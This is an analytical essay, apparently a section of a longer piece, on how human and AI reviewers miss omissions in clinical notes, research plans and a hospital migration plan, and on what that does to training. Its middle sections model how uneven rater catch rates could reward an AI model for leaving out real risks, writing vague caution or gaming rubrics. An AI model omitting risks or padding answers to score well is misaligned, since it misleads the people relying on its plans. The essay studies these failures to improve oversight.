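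| Method | Catch rate for notes with an omission | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the transcript's facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One evolved prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no reviewer had the highest catch rate, but it also flagged nearly a third of the sound notes. Telling an AI reviewer to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, both flawed and sound.

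The third method splits the work into steps. A model first lists the medically important facts in the transcript, about 39 of them, without seeing the note. Another stage removes doubtful or repeated facts and grades how much each remaining fact matters. A model then checks whether the note contains each fact. Finally, the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so an average score hardly separates them. In a smaller test, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of notes with an omission, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%. Both methods had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A plan with 38 good steps and no way to undo them could get a high average score for the same reason.

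A program produced the evolved prompt by repeatedly rewriting a prompt and keeping the versions that scored better. The winning prompt told the model to list the facts first and then check each one, which is much the same method the researchers used. It worked well only when the model had room to reason. Each check cost about five cents but produced only a score. The step-by-step system cost 45 cents per check and named the missing fact.

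The list accounted for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary AI reviewer the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on paired notes rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. A hospital that gives an AI reviewer a migration checklist should therefore probably ask for an answer on every item rather than an overall opinion of the plan.

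Both of the better methods still missed most notes with an omission. They did better when the missing fact was critical, with the first catching 39.7% of these omissions and the second 58.9%. When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the first caught none of the 57 omissions and the second caught four. These omissions are usually the least harmful, since a careful reader can still find the fact.

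### How far the results from clinical notes can be trusted

In the main tests, the AI reviewers had no allowance for reasoning, and their answers were capped at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). With a large allowance, one ordinary reviewer's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. That is nearly half the distance to 0.79, the score achieved by checking each fact separately, so the main results understate how well a reviewer can do with an ordinary prompt.

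The choice of model also matters. The main tests used a GPT model, but Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model. Those two scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the gap remained. However, one of them caught about 20% of notes with an omission while flagging fewer than 4% of sound ones, close to the result of the step-by-step system. An ordinary prompt may therefore be reasonably useful with some models.

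The researchers also have a commercial interest. The lead author gives an address at Composo, and one of the other AI reviewers in the study came from the researchers' own commercial evaluation system. A company that sells AI evaluation benefits if ordinary AI reviewers look inadequate and a more elaborate method looks better. But the researchers did publish their own reviewer's low score on omissions, 0.518.

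The test could also favour methods that list facts from transcripts, because Fox and colleagues built it that way. They respond that a simpler fact-listing method, with different prompts, did about as well on paired notes. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the step-by-step system and an ordinary reviewer disagreed, without revealing which judgement came from which. The physician agreed with the step-by-step system on all ten, but was a co-author of the study.

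The cut-offs from the constructed pairs no longer worked on real notes from commercial products. The evolved prompt flagged 85.1% of notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. A new cut-off lowered these figures to 32.2% and 5.2%. Anyone using such a reviewer would need a collection of sound documents of the same kind to set the cut-off.

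### When there is nothing to list from

The methods that worked all began with a transcript of everything that was said, so a model could list the facts by reading it, including any missing from the note. The hospital's plan has no transcript to check against, so an AI reviewer has to list what the plan should contain from its training and whatever the hospital tells it. This is closer to writing an answer key, a task on which Chen and colleagues found models weak.

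This may be less of a problem for the recovery step than for other items. Guides to database migration discuss recovery at length, so a capable model would probably list it when asked what a good plan needs. The model would be less likely to list a step for telling the night pharmacy that the move is finished, because that step depends on how this hospital works. The hospital could supply some of this missing information, such as a list of systems that use the database and reports on earlier migrations. An AI reviewer could then turn these into items and check the plan for each one, much as the step-by-step system did with transcripts.

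Like a human reviewer, an AI reviewer should probably write its list before it sees the plan, as the step-by-step system did with the notes. But if the same model wrote the plan, the list may have the same gaps, so a different model might do better. None of these studies measured how often AI reviewers find missing steps in a plan that has no source, and the catch rates for clinical notes should not be used to predict that rate.

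### What people do when an aid flags nothing

An AI reviewer with a low catch rate can still help if people recheck the notes it flags and don't assume the rest are complete. Suppose 30% of notes have an omission. If the evolved prompt flags a note, the chance of an omission rises to about 72%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 22%, because the prompt misses nearly two thirds of the notes that have omissions.

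Experiments with other automated aids suggest that people who have an aid often stop checking for themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid that alerted them to events. When the aid failed to report an event that appeared on both groups' instruments, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without it.

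Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found a similar result with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers who saw the software's output detected fewer of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers who worked without it.

Experience seems to protect people only partly from an AI system's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A wrong rating is a commission error, so this experiment shows how far people defer to an aid but does not measure what happens when the aid fails to flag something.

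The *CARE* study is more encouraging, since the clinicians' own highlights showed no overall sign that the software's marks had made them stop searching. But the clinicians could have caught fewer of the omissions that the software left unmarked without this showing in the overall figure.

Whether an aid helps depends on the size of that fall. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all omissions by herself, and an AI reviewer flags 37% of them. If she accepts every correct flag and keeps searching just as well for the rest, together they will catch about 68%. If her catch rate for unflagged omissions drops to 30%, a fall about as steep as the one in the flight experiment, they will catch 56%. If it drops below about 21%, she would do better without the AI reviewer. A hospital could reduce this risk by having her write down what she thinks is missing before she sees the flags.

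## What missed omissions do to ratings and to the models trained on them

If a reviewer misses the gap in the hospital's plan, that hospital may have trouble on a Saturday night. When the person who misses it is a rater whose rating becomes training data, the effect can spread to plans the AI model writes for other hospitals. Training makes highly rated outputs more likely, so the result depends on how much a missing risk lowers a rating compared with a wrong statement. If raters catch wrong statements more often than omissions, then even though nobody wants it to, training can favour leaving risks out.

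### When mentioning a risk pays

Suppose an AI model is drafting the hospital's plan, and the night pharmacy's dispensing cabinets might stop receiving orders after the move. Let p be the probability the model assigns to this risk being real. The model can mention the risk or leave it out. Using invented numbers, suppose a correct mention earns 1 point, while wrongly mentioning the risk or wrongly leaving it out loses 10 points if the rater catches the mistake. Mistakes the rater doesn't catch lose no points.

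Let w be the rater's catch rate for wrong statements and o her catch rate for omissions. For simplicity, treat leaving the risk out as an omission whatever p is. The average scores are then

mention: p − 10w(1 − p)

leave out: −10o

Mentioning the risk scores better when

p − 10w(1 − p) > −10o

p(1 + 10w) > 10(w − o)

p > 10(w − o) / (1 + 10w)

If a rater catches everything, w and o are both 1, so the right-hand side is zero and mentioning the risk raises the expected rating at any p above 0. If a rater catches 60% of wrong statements and 25% of omissions, the right-hand side is 3.5/7, or 0.5, so mentioning a risk raises the expected rating only if the risk is more likely than not to be real.

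The table shows the average scores for a risk with a 30% chance of being real. The last row uses the rough catch rates of the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients.

| Wrong statements caught | Omissions caught | Score for mentioning | Score for leaving out | Mentioning pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −6.7 | −10.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 25% | −3.9 | −2.5 | 0.50 |
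| 30% | 30% | −1.8 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 35% | 30% | −2.2 | −3.0 | 0.11 |

A 30% chance that the pharmacy stops getting orders clearly belongs in the plan, but the rater in the second row gives a higher score to a plan that omits it. Training favours whatever scores better on average, so the rater's preference matters even if the AI model doesn't reason about raters.

If the two catch rates are equal, the incentive to leave risks out disappears, however low the rates are. It therefore matters a great deal whether trained reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors, which is disputed. The doctors' figures suggest only a weak incentive, but that study was too small to rule out a strong one. When the rates are equal but low, training would still push in the right direction, though less strongly. At p = 0.3, mentioning the risk is worth 3.3 points more than leaving it out if the rater catches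 everything, but only 1.2 points more if she catches 30% of each kind of error.

The simplification about omissions affects the size of the result. If leaving out a risk counts as an omission only when the risk is real, the score for leaving it out becomes −10op, and mentioning it scores better when p is above 10w/(1 + 10w + 10o). That threshold is 0.48 for a rater who catches everything and 0.63 for one who catches 60% of wrong claims and 25% of omissions. The uneven rater still discourages the AI model from mentioning risks, but raises the threshold by about 0.16, compared with 0.5 under the simplification.

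Equal catch rates may also not be enough if raters have omission bias and are lenient about the gaps they notice. Suppose a rater catches 30% of each kind but takes off only 4 points for an omission. Under the original simplification, leaving the risk out then lowers the rating by 1.2 points on average, and mentioning it gives a higher expected rating only when p is above 0.45.

An AI model can also avoid the choice by being vague. "Test all connected systems before going live" is hard to fault, and it makes a plan look careful. If raters never mark such a sentence as wrong, including it scores better than saying nothing, at any p. Training could therefore produce plans with much general caution and few specific risks. A section headed "Risks" might also make a rater less likely to ask what it leaves out.

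### How a second plan helps

Raters often compare two outputs instead of scoring one. As with the cars in the consumer study, comparing them helps a rater notice that a plan lacks a recovery step only if the other plan has one.

Suppose each of two plans omits the step with probability q, independently of the other. The probability that exactly one omits it is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

| Chance that each plan omits the step | Pairs in which only one plan has it | Pairs in which both plans omit it |
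|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 32% | 64% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% |

The correction therefore weakens as the omission becomes habitual. Suppose a rater notices the missing recovery step in one in ten of the pairs that differ, and otherwise picks at random. She will choose the plan with the step in 55% of those pairs. If q is 0.5, then 1,000 comparisons will include about 500 pairs that differ, and the plan with the step will win by about 275 to 225. If q is 0.95, only about 95 pairs will differ, and it will win by about 52 to 43, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

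The formula probably overestimates how many pairs will differ, because two plans for the same request tend to have the same gaps. Suppose an AI model omits the step 90% of the time for half of all requests and 10% of the time for the other half. It omits the step 50% of the time on average, but only 18% of pairs will differ.

Developers could sustain the correction by pairing plans from different sources. If the second source omits the recovery step half the time, independently of the first, only one plan will include the step in half of the pairs, whatever q is for the first source. Comparing more plans from one AI model would also help. When q is 0.95, the chance that at least one plan includes the step is about 10% for two plans and 56% for sixteen, although few raters could read sixteen migration plans closely.

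### What happens to ratings when raters notice more

An older experiment shows that ratings can fall when raters get help finding faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise short summaries that answered a question about a longer text. Raters listed as many faults as they could and rated each summary from 1 to 7. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight AI-written critiques, which they could adopt or ignore.

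| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written summaries in which raters found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of AI-written summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found in misleading human-written summaries | 27% | 45% |

Most of the AI critiques were about coverage, meaning content that the summary should have included. For example, one summary of a story's setting didn't mention that the story took place in a video game. When raters had help, coverage critiques also increased the most, while accuracy critiques increased less. The unaided raters seem to have been too generous by their own standards, partly because they missed omissions.

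But the experiment didn't isolate omissions. The deliberate flaws were not all omissions, and raters with help found more faults of every kind, so the fall of 0.7 points can't be attributed to coverage alone. Most of the additional faults were minor. A list of complaints might also lower a rating by making the rater more critical. Saunders and colleagues checked for one version of this problem by asking the writers of the misleading summaries which critiques were valid. The writers accepted 71% of the critiques from raters with help and 73% of those from raters without it, so the help does not seem to have led raters to accept many more bad critiques.

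These AI critics concentrated on omissions, even though AI reviewers in later tests found wrong statements more easily. One likely reason is that every summary leaves something out, so a complaint about coverage is easy to make. The critics also had to produce a critique even if the summary was perfect. They had the full text to draw on, and naming something a summary lacks is much easier than naming the one omission that matters.

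### Ratings of AI-written research plans

Research proposals are more like the hospital's plan, because reviewers have no source that contains everything a proposal should cover. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected four one-page plans for each of eight research projects, one by a researcher and one by each of three AI models from mid-2025. Four human reviewers and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 on four aspects, without knowing who wrote them. The figures for the AI reviewers are averages of the two.

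| Aspect | AI plans, human reviewers | Human plans, human reviewers | AI plans, AI reviewers | Human plans, AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.77 | 3.69 | 4.92 | 3.75 |
| Methods | 3.46 | 3.72 | 4.60 | 3.94 |
| Resources and tools | 3.55 | 3.38 | 4.35 | 3.19 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | 3.24 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 3.25 |

The study can't show how much an omission lowers a score. The AI plans did worst on feasibility, timeline and risk with both sets of reviewers, possibly because they left out important risks, but the human reviewers gave the human plans almost the same score on this aspect. The aspect also combines missing risks with unrealistic timelines, which are doubtful statements rather than omissions, and which reviewers often gave as a sign of AI authorship. In addition, the methods section had to be under 300 words, so every author had to leave a lot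 out.

The AI reviewers' scores are more worrying for training. They rated AI plans about a point higher than human plans overall and gave them nearly full marks for clarity. The total score averaged the four aspects, so a plan that lost two points for ignoring risks could make up the loss by gaining two for clarity. An AI model trained on such totals might learn to write tidier plans without addressing more of what could go wrong. The AI reviewers also treated a standard-looking step about reducing risks as a sign that an AI model had written the plan. We would expect AI models to write such steps if vague warnings are an easy way to score well, but Liu and colleagues did not study where the habit came from.

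Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI-written proposals an experienced AI safety researcher prefers. They chose 92 pairs for which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. By their estimate, other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time when it saw both proposals and 58% when it scored them one at a time, compared with 50% for guessing.

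*TASTE* did not isolate omissions either. Its raters were choosing ideas for a research programme that would develop the proposals further, so they were instructed not to penalise details that a team could easily fix later. That is reasonable for a research idea, but it means a missing step might not lower a proposal's rating even if every rater noticed it. The same instruction would not suit a hospital's migration plan, because the hospital needs the recovery step before the move.

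The researchers first scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In 17% of the disagreements, the main cause was that one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% it was that one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. When raters said they were strongly confident, researchers outside the pair agreed with them 59% of the time before the discussion and 68% afterwards. Averaging the two original scores gave only 57% agreement, so the discussions seem to have added information that the scores didn't contain. Some of it could have come from researchers pointing out gaps to each other, but Baig and colleagues did not count how often this happened.

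The researchers may also have had too little time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A rater with ten minutes will probably spend most of that time understanding what the proposal says.

The AI models had a different weakness. Their written explanations suggest that they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only 31% of these when it could see the question, and on 47% when Baig and colleagues hid it. Eighteen pairs are too few for precise figures, but the problem could easily affect the hospital. If it asks for a plan to move patient records and doesn't mention recovery, a plan can answer the request well without including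 a way back to the old system.

Scores from AI reviewers may also vary too little for a plan with a serious omission to score much worse than a complete one. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), scientists rated AI-written hypotheses based on their own recent papers. The scientists were often harsh about weak ideas, but AI reviewers placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the AI reviewers to use extreme scores made little difference. They did somewhat better when comparing two hypotheses directly, agreeing with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time. The study tested hypotheses rather than plans, and nobody planted omissions in them.

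Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the scientists' preferences, and it predicted those preferences better than the AI reviewers did. This is a good way to teach an AI reviewer what experts value, but it can't correct oversights that the experts share.

None of these four studies removed a step from an AI-written plan and measured how the rating changed. An experiment like that would supply the number the calculation needs. Suppose raters take off four points when they know about the missing recovery step, but only one on average when they have to notice it themselves. The penalty in the training data would then be a quarter of what it should be, as if raters caught 25% of omissions and penalised those in full.

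### Whether a preference for longer answers solves the problem

Raters often favour longer answers, and a strong enough preference for length could cancel the incentive to leave risks out. If the rater who catches 60% of wrong statements and 25% of omissions gives a bonus of b points for an extra sentence, the threshold falls from 0.5 to (3.5 − b)/7. A bonus of 1 point lowers it to 0.36, and a bonus of 3.5 points to zero.

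But the rater would give the same bonus, b, to a sentence about anything else. Adding the pharmacy risk, which has a 30% chance of being real, changes the average score by b − 1.4 points, because it replaces a score of −2.5 with one of −3.9. Adding another detail about copying tables, which has a 99% chance of being right, changes it by b + 0.9. The safe detail is about 2.3 points better whatever the bonus is. If the plan has a length limit, safe details may crowd out uncertain risks. Without a limit, the plan may include both, but the rater will have more text to check and probably less attention left for what is missing.

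A preference for length could even cause a rater to miss an omission when comparing two answers. The rater might choose a ten-page plan without a recovery step over a six-page plan with one, because the longer plan seems more thorough. Training on that choice would then reward the plan that lacks the step.

### Rubrics and the items their authors forget

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. It can turn an absence into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the plan explain how to restore the old system?"

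*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to score AI-written research plans. AI models wrote plans for research ideas taken from recently published papers. An AI model also wrote the rubrics, based on what the original researchers had done. One plan, for a study of attacks that get around an AI model's safety rules, received a "no" because it lacked an analysis of how the results depended on task difficulty. The plan read well without that analysis, and a rater who had only the plan might not have thought of it.

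AI reviewers answered such questions fairly well when Huang and colleagues compared their answers with those of human experts on 30 plans. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that o4-mini correctly answered "no" for about 88% of the items that a plan lacked, and GPT-5-mini for about 72%. They wrongly answered "no" for about 8% and 3%, respectively, of the items that were there. Both caught a much larger share of missing items than AI reviewers that had to find omissions in clinical notes by themselves, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. All the AI reviewers of these plans still leaned towards "yes", so they typically erred by giving a plan credit for something it lacked.

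The rubrics also had gaps. Huang and colleagues excluded timelines, logistics and human expertise, which make up much of a hospital's migration plan, because AI models can't easily assess them. Eight researchers judged how well the rubrics covered the essential parts of a plan and gave average scores of 4.0 to 4.75 out of 5, depending on the section. These scores are good, but the rubrics were easier to write well because a published paper described what a sound project had included. The hospital has no such paper, and an AI model that writes a rubric without one may leave out items, as it may with answer keys.

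Developers also use rubrics for health questions. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores answers against criteria written by medical experts, with a separate score for completeness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has a section on HealthBench. A completeness score comes closer to isolating omissions than an overall rating does, because it depends on whether the answer contains the listed items. But it does not show whether raters without the list would have noticed the gaps, which matters when developers train on ordinary ratings.

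Developers can also use rubric scores as rewards in training, which might teach a model to mention listed items even when they are irrelevant. Suppose a reviewer with a rubric catches 88% of omissions among the listed items and still catches 60% of wrong statements. The earlier formula then gives a threshold of −0.4. A probability can't be negative, so mentioning a listed item always scores better on average, even when it is certainly irrelevant. At p = 0, mentioning it loses 6 points on average and leaving it out loses 8.8. An AI model might therefore warn about dispensing cabinets in a hospital that has none. Rubric authors can reduce this problem by asking whether each item is correct and relevant to the hospital, not just whether the plan mentions it.

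The incentive to leave out risks that are not on the rubric remains and may grow, because a rater who has answered forty questions may feel that she has finished. If she then catches only 10% of unlisted omissions instead of 25%, the threshold for mentioning an unlisted risk rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

A rubric could still be well worth using. If it lists 80% of the important items, the reviewer will catch about 72% of all omissions (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with 25% without it. But if developers keep training on the same rubric, the model's plans will eventually include nearly every listed item. The remaining omissions will mostly be items the rubric doesn't list, so the plans will get excellent scores whether or not they are complete.

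Developers therefore need a way to find new items. They could ask some raters to list what they expect a plan to cover before seeing the plan or the rubric, and then add anything important that the rubric lacks. Hospitals could contribute reports of migrations that went wrong. If a pharmacy lost its orders because nobody had planned for it, developers could add an item about the pharmacy to the next version of the rubric.
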